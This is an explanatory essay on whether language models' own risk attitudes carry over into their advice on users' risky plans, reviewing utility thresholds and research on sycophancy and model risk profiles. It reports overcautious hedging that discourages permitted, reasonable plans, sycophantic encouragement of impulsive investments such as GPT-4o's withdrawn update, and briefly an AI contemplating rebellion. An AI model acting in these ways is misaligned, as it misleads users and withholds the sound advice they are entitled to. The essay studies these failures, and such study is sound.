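# Whether a language model's own risk aversion shapes its verdicts on users' risky plans

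## How a model reaches a verdict on a risky personal plan

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat programs built on large language models, systems that learn to write from very large bodies of text. People consult them about their lives as well as their work, including whether to change career, found a company, make a large purchase or take up a dangerous sport. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of the conversations in its sample were requests for personal guidance. An assistant's verdict is its overall judgement, stated or clearly implied, on whether the user should go ahead with a plan.

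Suppose a user has $100,000 in savings and asks whether to put $40,000 of it into a friend's startup. If the company succeeds, she gets $120,000 back; if it fails, she gets nothing. One assistant recommends the investment and another advises her to keep her money. They may disagree about the company's chances, or the discouraging assistant may be more cautious in general. It might also pick the safe option in a lottery test, and that caution may have shaped its advice to her. Assistants also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which makes the effect of caution harder to detect. A user who is eager to invest may get a yes from a model that would otherwise have said no. Researchers have mostly studied caution and agreement separately, and much of the evidence on how they combine is indirect.

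### Four inputs to a verdict

Four things go into a verdict on the friend's company. The assistant needs an estimate of the odds, which are rarely given in real life. It needs a view of the stakes, since $40,000 matters more to someone who pays the rent from the same account than to someone with a pension and no dependants. It applies some attitude to risk, whether its own, the user's or one that it treats as standard. It has often also picked up the user's lean, which is whether they signal that they are for the plan, against it or neither.

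A plan's odds and stakes alone do not determine whether someone should take the risk. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of a patient who must choose between two treatments. One will certainly shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it, an average loss of 1.8 years. A patient who values every year equally and believes these figures could sensibly choose either. Some decision theorists disagree and hold that a rational person always takes the option with the best average value. But most people do not choose that way. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, review lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse.

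### One venture and three attitudes to risk

Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. Economists usually represent it with a utility function, *u*, which assigns each level of wealth a number for how much the decision-maker values it. If the function flattens as wealth grows, losing $40,000 hurts more than gaining $40,000 helps. The decision-maker judges a gamble by its average utility instead of its average dollar payoff. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount the decision-maker values as much as the gamble.

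The user in the example ends up with $180,000 if the startup succeeds and $60,000 if it fails. At even odds the average is $120,000, $20,000 more than she has now. A risk-neutral adviser, for whom utility rises in a straight line with wealth, looks only at that average and recommends the investment.

An adviser with logarithmic utility, *u*(*w*) = ln *w*, values the venture at the square root of 60,000 × 180,000, or about $103,900. That is slightly more than the $100,000 she would keep by staying out, so this adviser also recommends going ahead.

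Logarithmic utility is one case of what economists call constant relative risk aversion, in which a single number, γ, sets the degree of risk aversion. Utility is logarithmic when γ = 1 and *u*(*w*) = *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for other values, with γ = 0 being risk neutral. With γ = 3 the function becomes −1/(2*w*²) and the certainty equivalent drops to about $80,500, so an adviser with this utility function tells the user to keep her money.

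Each adviser also has an acceptance threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the adviser recommends going ahead. It is the probability *p* that makes the venture exactly as good as the $100,000 in hand:

*p* = [*u*(100,000) − *u*(60,000)] / [*u*(180,000) − *u*(60,000)]

The break-even probability of success is 40,000/120,000, or a third, for the risk-neutral adviser, ln(100/60)/ln(180/60), or about 46%, for the logarithmic adviser, and 72% for an adviser with γ = 3.

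| Adviser's attitude | Certainty equivalent at even odds | Verdict at even odds | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $120,000 | Go ahead | 33% |
| Logarithmic utility | about $103,900 | Go ahead | about 46% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | about $80,500 | Decline | 72% |

The facts about the company are the same in every row. If its chance of success is 60%, the logarithmic adviser and the more cautious one give the user opposite verdicts, even though neither has misjudged the business.

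These two advisers' attitudes to risk matter less when the stakes are smaller. If the user were putting in $4,000 for a chance at $12,000, the logarithmic adviser's threshold would fall to about 35% and the more cautious adviser's to about 37%, both close to neutral. People, though, are often cautious over sums this small or smaller. The payoffs in Holt and Laury's low-stakes lotteries never exceeded $3.85, and Clatterbuck and colleagues report considerable risk aversion in them. In risk-weighted expected utility, which Thoma credits to the philosopher Lara Buchak, a decision-maker can value every extra dollar equally and still give extra weight to the bad outcome. If such an adviser treats a chance *p* of success as *p*², its threshold is about 58% for both the startup and the $4,000 version. A cautious score on small lotteries therefore does not convert directly into a threshold for a $40,000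 decision.

Scores of that kind are what researchers have to work with. A model's measured risk attitude is its score on a risk test, which may consist of lottery choices, a card game, a game of inflating a balloon before it bursts, or a questionnaire. One item in the questionnaire that Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, with a higher score for each riskier choice. They also fitted utility functions to models' choices between pairs of lotteries. Because a model may not choose the same way every time, their formula gives only a probability of taking the risky option:

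P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*U*(risky) − *U*(safe))))

Here *U* is the average utility of an option, and β measures how sharply the choice responds to the difference in utility between options. If verdicts vary in the same way, a threshold of 72% is the point at which yes and no are equally likely. Wang and colleagues warn that a fitted function is informative about a model's attitude only if it predicts the model's choices well.

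### Whose attitude the assistant should apply

An adviser who knows the odds and the stakes still has to choose an attitude to risk. Thoma describes the main positions for people who choose on someone else's behalf. On a permissive view, they may apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. On a required view, they must apply the same attitude, such as risk neutrality, whoever is involved. On a deferential view, they must adopt the attitude of the person affected. Makins, in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, defends deference in medicine, arguing that the usual case against paternalism applies to a patient's attitude to risk as well as her view of the possible outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues find deference the most plausible rule for an AI system that acts as its user's representative, but are less certain about one that serves only as a tool.

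There is a strong case for deferring to the user on the startup question, because the money and the decision are both hers. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when the choice would ordinarily be the other person's. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its models, similarly says that Claude may express concern about a "risky personal venture" but should respect that the decision is the person's own. It also treats excessive caution as a real drawback. These considerations do not set an acceptance threshold, and an assistant could respect the user's decision while giving her a verdict based on far more caution than she would apply herself.

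The rest of the discussion uses the user's risk tolerance as its benchmark, meaning how much risk she is both willing and able to bear. Willingness and ability can differ, since she may love a gamble but be unable to live on $60,000, or be nervous about a loss she could easily absorb. Her willingness may also depend on the time span she has in mind. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that savers who make the safe choice at every step can end up with much less for retirement, which they may fear more than the risks they avoided.

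### Carry-over and sycophancy

Carry-over, which some call leakage, is the effect of a model's own risk attitude on its verdict, beyond what the plan's odds, the stakes and the user's risk tolerance warrant. Suppose the startup has a 60% chance of success, the assistant knows this, and the user has the same risk tolerance as the logarithmic adviser. Her threshold is then about 46%, well below the plan's odds. If the assistant advises against the investment because it applies its own threshold of 72%, the difference between the two thresholds is carry-over. A risk-seeking model would instead recommend ventures that are too risky for her. The term does not imply a fault, since some carry-over would be acceptable on the permissive view.

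Human advisers can carry their own attitudes to risk into their advice. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied Canadian households and found that the adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than a broad set of client traits, including risk tolerance. An adviser's own investments strongly predicted the client's. Clients may choose advisers who resemble them, but the adviser's influence remained important when the researchers controlled for stable differences between clients, including unobserved ones. In the working-paper version of *Retail Financial Advice*, advisers led their clients to take more risk. However, Thoma cites a meta-analysis of experiments by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu in which people choosing for others did not consistently follow either the others' attitudes to risk or their own, so carry-over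 has to be shown in each case.

Sycophancy means shifting a verdict toward the one the user favors for reasons unrelated to the plan's merits. Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success, below the user's threshold of 46%. An assistant is being sycophantic if it advises against the investment when she asks neutrally but recommends it when she adds that she has practically signed already. If she adds instead that the company has just won a large contract, the verdict may reasonably change because the odds have changed. Anthropic's examples of sycophantic encouragement include telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call" and describing an expensive purchase as "a great investment in yourself." Sycophancy can also look like prudence, as when an assistant advises a user against a good investment only because she is frightened and hopes to hear that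 she should stay out.

Both tendencies could arise from the way developers build these systems. They first pre-train a model on text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and finally apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Alignment training is the training after pre-training that makes a model helpful, honest and harmless, usually with feedback from people or other AI systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this went wrong. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model began, among other things, "urging impulsive actions," and the company withdrew the update within days. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's report from that period that ChatGPT had called an absurd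 product idea genius and urged a $30,000 investment.

### Why a cautious verdict does not show carry-over

ChatGPT does not always encourage such plans. Tangermann reports in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job* that it later discouraged a user from leaving a job for a terrible business idea. This does not show that the model is risk-averse. If the idea had a 10% chance of success and payoffs like the startup's, all three advisers in the table would have said no, including the one with no risk aversion.

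The same difficulty affects less extreme cases. An assistant's advice against a risky plan shows only that its estimate of the odds of success fell below its threshold. A risk-neutral assistant that gives a startup a 30% chance of success will advise against it, and so will a very cautious one that gives it a 70% chance. A researcher cannot attribute a cautious verdict to the model's attitude to risk without stating the odds or finding out what the model believes them to be.

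Even a high threshold may come from something other than the model's own attitude to risk. It may reflect the user's caution, if she has said that she could not sleep with $40,000 at risk. If she has said nothing about her tolerance, the assistant may be following a default for people whose risk attitudes are unknown. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak argues that anyone choosing for such a person should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Mogensen's *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* sets out the same default but disputes some of the arguments others have based on it. An assistant that follows this default would be cautious with strangers even if it took large risks when choosing lotteries for itself.

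Or the assistant may have hardly weighed the plan and instead followed an advice convention. This is a learned habit, such as hedging or referring the user to a professional, that a model applies whatever the odds. A model with the referral habit would send the user to a financial adviser whether her startup had a 20% or a 90% chance of success. Anthropic discusses a hypothetical rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, and worries that training on it could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the user.

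An encouraging verdict is just as hard to interpret. At even odds, a model with a threshold of 72% should advise against the startup, but if the user clearly wants to invest, sycophancy may lead the model to recommend it anyway. Its answer would then show none of its caution, though it might be fully cautious with the next user who asks the same question without showing a preference.

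## Four explanations of cautious and encouraging verdicts

An assistant that gives a verdict on the friend's startup may be applying its own attitude to risk, agreeing with the user, following a habit of advice-giving, or judging the plan soundly from the little it knows. Each explanation has a plausible mechanism and can account for encouragement as well as caution.

### Carry-over

Alignment training rewards models for avoiding harm. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) describes a widely used data set that pairs a good and a bad answer to the same request. When a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer declines and the bad one gives instructions. A model could learn from this only that it should not help with bombs, but it could also become more cautious in general, and that might affect how it chooses between lotteries. Ouyang and colleagues suggest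 that developers' default alignment methods "implicitly discourage risk-taking," and that this is one likely reason why models differ in their attitudes to risk, along with differences in architecture and training data.

They also point to an experiment in which bankers wanted fewer risky assets after being reminded of their professional identity, which suggests that ethical or professional norms can make people more careful with money. The experiment supports the carry-over explanation less than it seems to, because the bankers may have been acting as they thought bankers should, without any change in their own attitude to risk.

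Research on character training explains in more detail how a general disposition might form. Developers describe the kind of agent they want and train the model to behave as though that description were always in front of it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this method to make models risk-averse on purpose in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They argue that the statement "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the model's character, whereas an instruction such as "whenever X, I do Y" is a rule for one situation. A model that has learned its character can work out how that character would respond to a question that never came up in training. Ordinary alignment training does not usually tell a model that it is risk-averse, so the carry-over explanation also requires the model to infer a cautious character from many examples of careful behavior.

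Such a disposition could affect advice whenever a user doesn't state her risk tolerance. The assistant still has to decide how much risk is acceptable in the startup, and it could base that on its own attitude, whether cautious or risk-seeking. The Canadian financial advisers whose own investments predicted their clients' may have been doing something similar.

### Agreement

The agreement explanation also attributes the verdicts to training, specifically to the preferences of the people who rate answers. These raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. If raters like answers that affirm the user's view, the assistant learns to give such answers.

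Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the early evidence for this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favored truthful answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply the account to risky decisions in *Position*, which calls for assistants that serve users' long-term well-being. They argue that when raters reward affirmation, models' answers conflate emotional support with endorsement and may encourage risky actions because such answers score well.

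Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference for agreement in the reward changes a model's behavior. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure just described. In their idealized version, training reweights every answer the model could give:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(*kr*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *k* is how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose recommending the startup earns enough more reward than advising against it to triple the odds of a recommendation. A model that previously recommended the startup half the time would now recommend it 75% of the time, while one that recommended it 2% of the time would rise to about 6%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that the effect almost disappears when the model is confident in its answer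 regardless of what the user thinks. On this account, agreement should matter most for plans the model was undecided about.

Training can make a model more agreeable even if agreeable answers don't earn higher rewards on average. If training optimizes strongly enough for reward, a few agreeable answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones. A rousing speech about following one's ambitions might be one such answer.

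An assistant's tendency to agree can decide its verdict only if users also reveal which way they lean. Shapira and colleagues count a stance as revealed if the user states it, implies it through the framing or tone of a question, or makes it clear over several messages. Their formal definition of sycophancy concerns false beliefs, but people can reveal a wish in the same ways. Someone who asks whether she should "finally stop playing it safe" and back her friend has made her preference fairly clear. If most users do this, an assistant could encourage eager users and discourage frightened ones without any settled attitude to risk of its own.

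### Advice conventions

A model may also have learned how advisers write without learning when their caution is appropriate. Financial columnists cannot see their readers' bank accounts, and doctors writing for the public cannot examine their readers, so both have good reason to hedge and recommend a consultation. A model trained on their writing can reproduce the hedging even when the user has supplied all the facts those writers lacked.

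van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compares the advice of four models with top-voted replies on a Reddit forum about relationships. The article describes a style that models carry from one context to another and that is "validating, risk-averse, and weakly directive." Safety alignment is one plausible cause, according to van Nuenen, together with the general design of assistants and the averaging of training data. Averaging matters because different communities give different advice, often bluntly. A model that blends them may produce advice that none of those communities would find firm enough.

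Van Nuenen distinguishes several degrees of permission in advice, which also apply to the startup decision. An assistant can tell the user that she may invest, or that she should consider it if the company's accounts are sound. It can also say that she deserves to pursue what matters to her, or that the decision sounds stressful. The last two answers acknowledge her feelings without telling her what to do, but an eager user might hear encouragement in them and a nervous user might hear a warning.

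This explanation differs from carry-over, though both predict caution. A risk-averse adviser will recommend a venture once its odds are good enough, while a habitual hedger hedges whatever the odds. The two can also give opposite advice. A woman who asks whether to leave a violent partner may face less danger by leaving than by staying, so a risk-averse adviser should urge her to go. An adviser who habitually avoids firm recommendations might instead suggest that she communicate better with her partner.

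### Sober odds and a duty of care

The remaining explanation is that the assistant is right to be cautious. The user has heard her friend's pitch, while the assistant has learned from a large body of writing, including accounts of failed businesses. It may reasonably put the startup's chances well below her estimate. The same judgement would lead it to encourage a plan when it has good grounds for optimism.

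An adviser may also need to be careful because she has not said how much money she has. The earlier example gave her $100,000, but suppose the assistant knows only that she would put in $40,000 and get $120,000 back if the company succeeds. With logarithmic utility, the acceptance threshold is about 37% if she has $400,000 in savings and 68% if she has $45,000, since in the second case failure would leave her with only $5,000. If the assistant thinks these two amounts are equally likely, it should find the probability at which the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

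*p* = [ln(45/5) + ln(400/360)] / [ln(125/5) + ln(480/360)] ≈ 66%

The result is close to the poorer user's threshold because she has far more to lose. At a 60% chance of success, the assistant should therefore advise against the investment, although it is no more risk-averse than the logarithmic adviser who recommended the investment to a user with $100,000. If the assistant's user then mentions that she has $400,000, the assistant should change its verdict.

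If the offer will stay open, that is a further reason to lean toward caution, because she can invest next month after learning more but may not be able to get her money back if she invests now.

This argument supports careful advice more clearly than it supports a negative verdict. An assistant that lacks an important fact can ask for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues also point out that chatbots mostly provide information for people to use in planning, so they affect the world largely through human decisions. A user who knows her own savings can correct for what the assistant does not know, as long as it explains what its verdict depends on. If it gives only a verdict, she cannot tell whether it assumed she had $45,000 or $400,000.

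### Where the explanations are compatible

All four explanations could apply to a single answer. Suppose an eager user asks about a startup with a 60% chance of success. The assistant has seen only a short pitch and estimates the chance at 50%. Because it does not know her savings, it requires a high chance of success before recommending the plan, and its own caution raises that threshold further. Her enthusiasm makes its answer more favorable, and out of habit it adds a paragraph about consulting a financial adviser. She receives a lukewarm recommendation that none of these causes fully explains on its own.

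The training accounts are also compatible. Raters might reward warmth in one conversation and responsible-sounding warnings in another, and a model could learn both. Anderson and colleagues describe assistants that affirm users too readily and also hedge when giving guidance becomes uncomfortable. A single answer would do both if it praised the user's courage and then avoided the question.

### Whether a model has one attitude to risk

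The carry-over explanation works only if the attitude a model shows in a lottery persists when it gives advice. Ouyang and colleagues claim that each model has a stable "risk persona" across tasks and amounts of money. They also argue that alignment changes how a model processes risk, not just its surface response strategy, partly because their aligned models stayed conservative whether they played an investor or a manager.

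A model's attitude to risk might instead depend on the role it is playing. Dhoot and colleagues interpret their findings through the persona selection model, which treats a statement such as "I am risk-averse" as evidence about the character the assistant is playing. Under this interpretation, the character may be durable, but a prompt may also bring out a different one. A model that chooses cautiously between lotteries might advise like an enthusiastic startup mentor when the conversation turns to business, in which case its lottery score would poorly predict its verdicts.

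### Whether the attitude extends to the user's stakes

Even a stable attitude might apply only to the model's own resources. Dhoot and colleagues wrote their central trait this way, making the model risk-averse about "the resources under my control" in order to make AI agents safer. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that a misaligned AI with such preferences would often accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that might fail. They also argue that risk aversion can leave well-aligned AIs useful. Keeping them useful would be harder if the same attitude made them discourage users from taking reasonable risks.

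However, the distinction between its own stakes and the user's may matter less for a chatbot than for a person, because a chatbot that chooses a sure $40 over a gamble usually receives nothing either way. It may answer as it imagines a sensible person would, and it might assume that same person's risk tolerance when a user hasn't stated their own. Its lottery choices and its advice would then match, but the shared attitude would be a guess about people in general. By contrast, a model that treated the lottery as its own and the startup as the user's could be cautious about one and neutral about the other.

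### How strong agreement is

A model's tendency to agree with the user could override every other influence on its verdict or only soften the wording. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences, because a choice between two answers cannot fully separate a better answer from one that is only more agreeable. On this view, collecting more comparisons does not help.

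Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, find a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable answers. In Anthropic's data, from the same collection that Sharma and colleagues used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. The two figures were almost equal in a data set with annotators from five countries. Those annotators also chose between answers, so this result counts against the claim that comparisons inevitably teach sycophancy. In high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreeable answers was weaker in Anthropic's data but stronger in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models.

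A weak preference among raters can still matter if training amplifies it as Shapira and colleagues describe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identify AI judges as another possible source of agreement, because developers may tell them to reward supportiveness or empathy, and the judges may treat disagreement as a failure of both. They also find that giving a model a profile of the user increases inappropriate agreement. An assistant's stored memories may show how much a user wants to leave her job even when she asks about it neutrally.

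### Whether caution tracks the odds

An assistant that judges plans soundly should eventually change its verdict from no to yes as the odds improve. Van Nuenen applies the same reasoning to relationship advice, asking whether models become less cautious as situations become clearer, as a well-calibrated adviser would. An assistant following a fixed convention for giving advice would keep hedging even as the odds improved. If an assistant has a strong tendency to agree with users, the user's leaning could affect its verdict more than a large change in the odds.

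Carry-over is harder to separate from sound judgement on this point, because a risk-averse model also responds to the odds. The assistant that did not know the user's savings had a threshold of 66%, close to the 72% of the most cautious adviser in the earlier table, and both would have advised against a startup with a 60% chance of success. Once the user explains that she has $400,000 and is comfortable with the risk, a sound adviser with logarithmic utility should lower its threshold to about 37%, while a model that is carrying over its own caution will still require better odds.

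## Whether models have a stable attitude to risk and what training does to it

A model can be consistent about risk in a narrow or broad sense. It is narrowly consistent if it responds to the same kind of gamble in much the same way every time. Broad consistency means that a model that is more cautious than others with lotteries is also more cautious with other risks, such as those in users' plans. Whether a model's own risk aversion carries over to its verdicts on those plans depends on broad consistency, for which the evidence is much weaker than for narrow consistency.

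### Choices between portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured the narrow kind in twelve models. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described only by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary around the average. It had to answer with a single letter, "A" or "B". A language model scores every possible next fragment of text and converts the scores into probabilities. In the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, which showed how strongly a model preferred a portfolio as well as which one it chose. They gave the five commercial models similar choices repeatedly and estimated their preferences from the answers.

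They summarized each model's choices with a simple utility function:

*V* = *m* − *b*(*s*² + *m*²)

Here *m* is the expected return in percent, *s* is the standard deviation, and *b* is how heavily the model penalizes risk. A model with *b* = 0 would be risk-neutral. All twelve models had a positive *b*, so all were risk-averse, but the values ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B.

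That range is wide enough to change decisions. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier portfolio has the higher value only if *b* is below about 0.0046, so Qwen3 8B would choose it and Ministral 3 8B would not. Models from the same company can also differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o (*b* of about 0.007) would choose the safer portfolio, while GPT-4o mini (about 0.004) would choose the riskier one.

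The models' choices were consistent in several ways. Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. The models also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score on this test, avoiding such a cycle in about 86% of the cases that could have produced one.

The strength of a model's preference for one portfolio was less stable. When both options were identical, many models almost always picked the one in the same position, usually the first. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders. They also added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in every respect. It should have made no difference, but the relative odds of choosing between the original two changed. Based on the average index scores, they changed by a factor of about 1.2 for Meta's Llama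 3.1 8B and about 15 for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

A shift of that size can reverse a close choice, but it does not matter when one option is far better. If verdicts shift similarly, a model whose threshold is near the startup's chance of success might change its answer because the user mentions a second, plainly worse venture. A single verdict on a borderline plan would then be poor evidence of the model's attitude to risk.

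There are two further reasons not to treat these values of *b* as settled traits. The utility function fitted some models much better than others, and among the commercial models it fitted Claude Sonnet 4.6 worst, so Wang and colleagues' warning about poorly fitting functions applies here. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. An assistant that writes several paragraphs about a startup has more opportunity to reach a different answer.

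### The same models in three tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three very different tasks to test whether their attitudes to risk were consistent across them. In one, the player steers a drone past obstacles while a hidden wind pushes it off course. In another, the player judges how urgently a patient with changing vital signs needs care. In the third, the player divides money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

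In each task, the player also rates the danger from 0 to 100, which helps separate a cautious attitude from a pessimistic estimate of the odds. Sun and colleagues sorted the choices into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve showing each model's typical choice at each danger rating. The model's score for risk attitude is the average height of that curve, so two models that rate the danger the same but act differently will get different scores.

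Most of the models were consistent when they were given the same situation repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost identical danger ratings each time and, for a given rating, made its usual choice in 99.7% of trials. xAI's Grok 4 did so in 80.3%, and its danger ratings varied more. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max chose consistently but gave widely varying ratings of the same drone flights.

Sun and colleagues ranked the models from most cautious to most aggressive in each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings do not agree and 1 when they are identical. *W* was 1.00 for five models (*p* = 0.017), but only after they excluded the sixth, Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the triage and investment rankings still matched perfectly, but each had a rank correlation of 0.33 with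 the drone ranking (*p* = 0.469). Calculated from the reported ranks, *W* for all six models is about 0.62 (*p* ≈ 0.10).

The agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be due to chance, even though leaving out an inconvenient model can make rankings seem to agree. If all three rankings were random, there would be at most a 1 in 2,400 chance that dropping one of the six models, whichever it was, would leave the other five in the same order in all three. This is good evidence that some models keep their relative positions across tasks. But a model can clearly fail to do so, since Grok 4 invested less aggressively than its flying suggested it would.

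Even for the five consistent models, a rank shows only which of two models is likely to be more cautious. Sun and colleagues found that the models' thresholds, and how sharply their choices responded to danger, varied from task to task. A high rank for caution in the investment task might suggest that a model would discourage more startup investments than the others, but it would not show whether the model requires a 50% or a 70% chance of success.

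The method also separates belief from attitude less cleanly than it appears to. Models may use the danger scale differently, with one writing 60 where another writes 80 for the same danger. The second model would then look bolder even if both acted identically. In the drone task, models rate the danger after the flight, when a bad flight may already have influenced the rating. That task measures caution by how often the model corrects its course compared with how often it moves forward, which may partly reflect how well it steers. This could explain why the drone task produced the exception.

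The six models' risk attitudes fell in a narrow part of the human range, near the average. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training pulls models toward a consensus by averaging many people's feedback, although they did not compare models before and after training. If models' attitudes are this similar, carry-over may produce smaller differences between assistants than between human advisers. Assistants could still share a bias, because an attitude close to the human average is too cautious for some users and too bold for others.

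### Self-descriptions and choices

Measuring risk attitude with a questionnaire takes less effort than any of these tasks. Ouyang and colleagues asked 50 models whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and how willing they were to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. They also gave the models three investment tests, and repeated each question and test 100 times. In one test, the model had $10 and could stake any part of it on a gamble. In another, it divided money between a stock index fund and government bonds. In the third, it chose among six options, ranging from a certain $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70.

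Models' self-descriptions were somewhat related to their choices. Those that more often called themselves risk-loving staked more on the $10 gamble, and those that more often called themselves risk-averse put less into stocks. But neither label predicted choices in all three investment tests.

Some models gave contradictory answers. Zephyr-7B-beta called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers but had the highest average willingness to take risks, at 8.11 out of 10. Baichuan2-7B-Chat always called itself risk-averse and rated its willingness at zero, but staked $5.90 of its $10. Results sometimes differed between the investment tests too. Google's Gemma 2 9B staked nothing on the gamble but gave the stock fund almost 7 points out of 10.

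The models were more consistent when only the amount of money changed. In the stock and bond test, their original ranking explained 73% of the variation in their ranking when the stakes were ten times higher, and 95% when they were a hundred times higher. In the other two investment tests, the figures ranged from 45% to 64%. This is better evidence for a stable "risk persona" within a single test than across different tests.

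In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked inside four small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to study the gap between how models describe their risk-taking and how they behave. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. In activation steering, researchers alter these numbers while the model is running and observe how its answers change.

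The researchers started with two contrasting sets of text, such as descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person. They averaged the model's activations on each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a direction, is a list of numbers that should represent the difference between boldness and caution. They added this direction to the activations in the model's middle layers as it answered a question, then asked the question again with the direction subtracted instead. They measured the direction's effect by the difference between the two answers.

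Almost any disturbance of the activations can change an answer a little, so Kocielnik and colleagues also tried random directions. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average effect. They tested every direction on two questionnaires and two games. One questionnaire covers general personality, and the other, DOSPERT, asks about willingness to take specific risks. The games are the balloon-inflating task and the Columbia Card Task, in which players decide how many cards to turn over before stopping, at the risk of hitting a loss.

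Steering directions built from descriptions of traits changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but had no clear effect on how they played the games in any of 40 tests. Steering a model toward the description of a risk-taker made it describe itself as one, but did not make it take more risks in the games. Stronger steering did not change this.

Kocielnik and colleagues also built directions from the models' own choices. They sorted card layouts by how many cards the model tended to turn over, then compared the activations for layouts it played boldly with those for layouts it played cautiously. They did the same for the balloon task. These directions had large effects on behavior in all 16 tests but little effect on questionnaire answers. A direction taken from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

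That result is evidence against a single internal setting for risk, but it has another possible explanation. A model may turn over more cards because a layout has better odds, so a direction built by comparing such layouts might represent the model's estimate of the odds in that game as well as, or instead of, its attitude to risk. An estimate of how many bad cards remain would have no obvious use in the balloon task, even if the model had the same attitude to risk in both tasks.

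Directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" initially seemed to affect both kinds of test, changing behavior in 11 of 16 tests and questionnaire answers in 24 of 32. But the instructions also mention large quantities, and a direction that only makes a model choose bigger numbers will make it look bold in a card game. When the researchers removed this and other superficial cues from the directions, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained, too little to distinguish it from the effect of random directions. The directions built from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect.

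Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changed behavior with one that changed self-report, and could move both together. When they reversed one of the two directions, the model's questionnaire answers and behavior moved in opposite ways in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. Agreement between a model's answers and its choices is, on its own, weak evidence that they have a common source.

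### Reconciling the two results

Sun and colleagues' three-task comparison compared models with one another, while Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiment tested whether a change inside one model would affect several of its outputs. Five models could rank in the same order on triage and investment even if each used separate internal processes for the two tasks. For instance, a developer that rewards careful answers in both medicine and finance might produce a model that is cautious in both but has no general aversion to risk.

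If a single attitude to risk governs both a model's choices between lotteries and its advice, changing those choices should also change its verdicts on startups. If training has instead produced two separate habits of caution, the model's lottery score might still predict its verdicts without influencing them. A correlation between the two would therefore be a useful warning sign, but a researcher would still need to show that the model's own attitude was shaping its advice.

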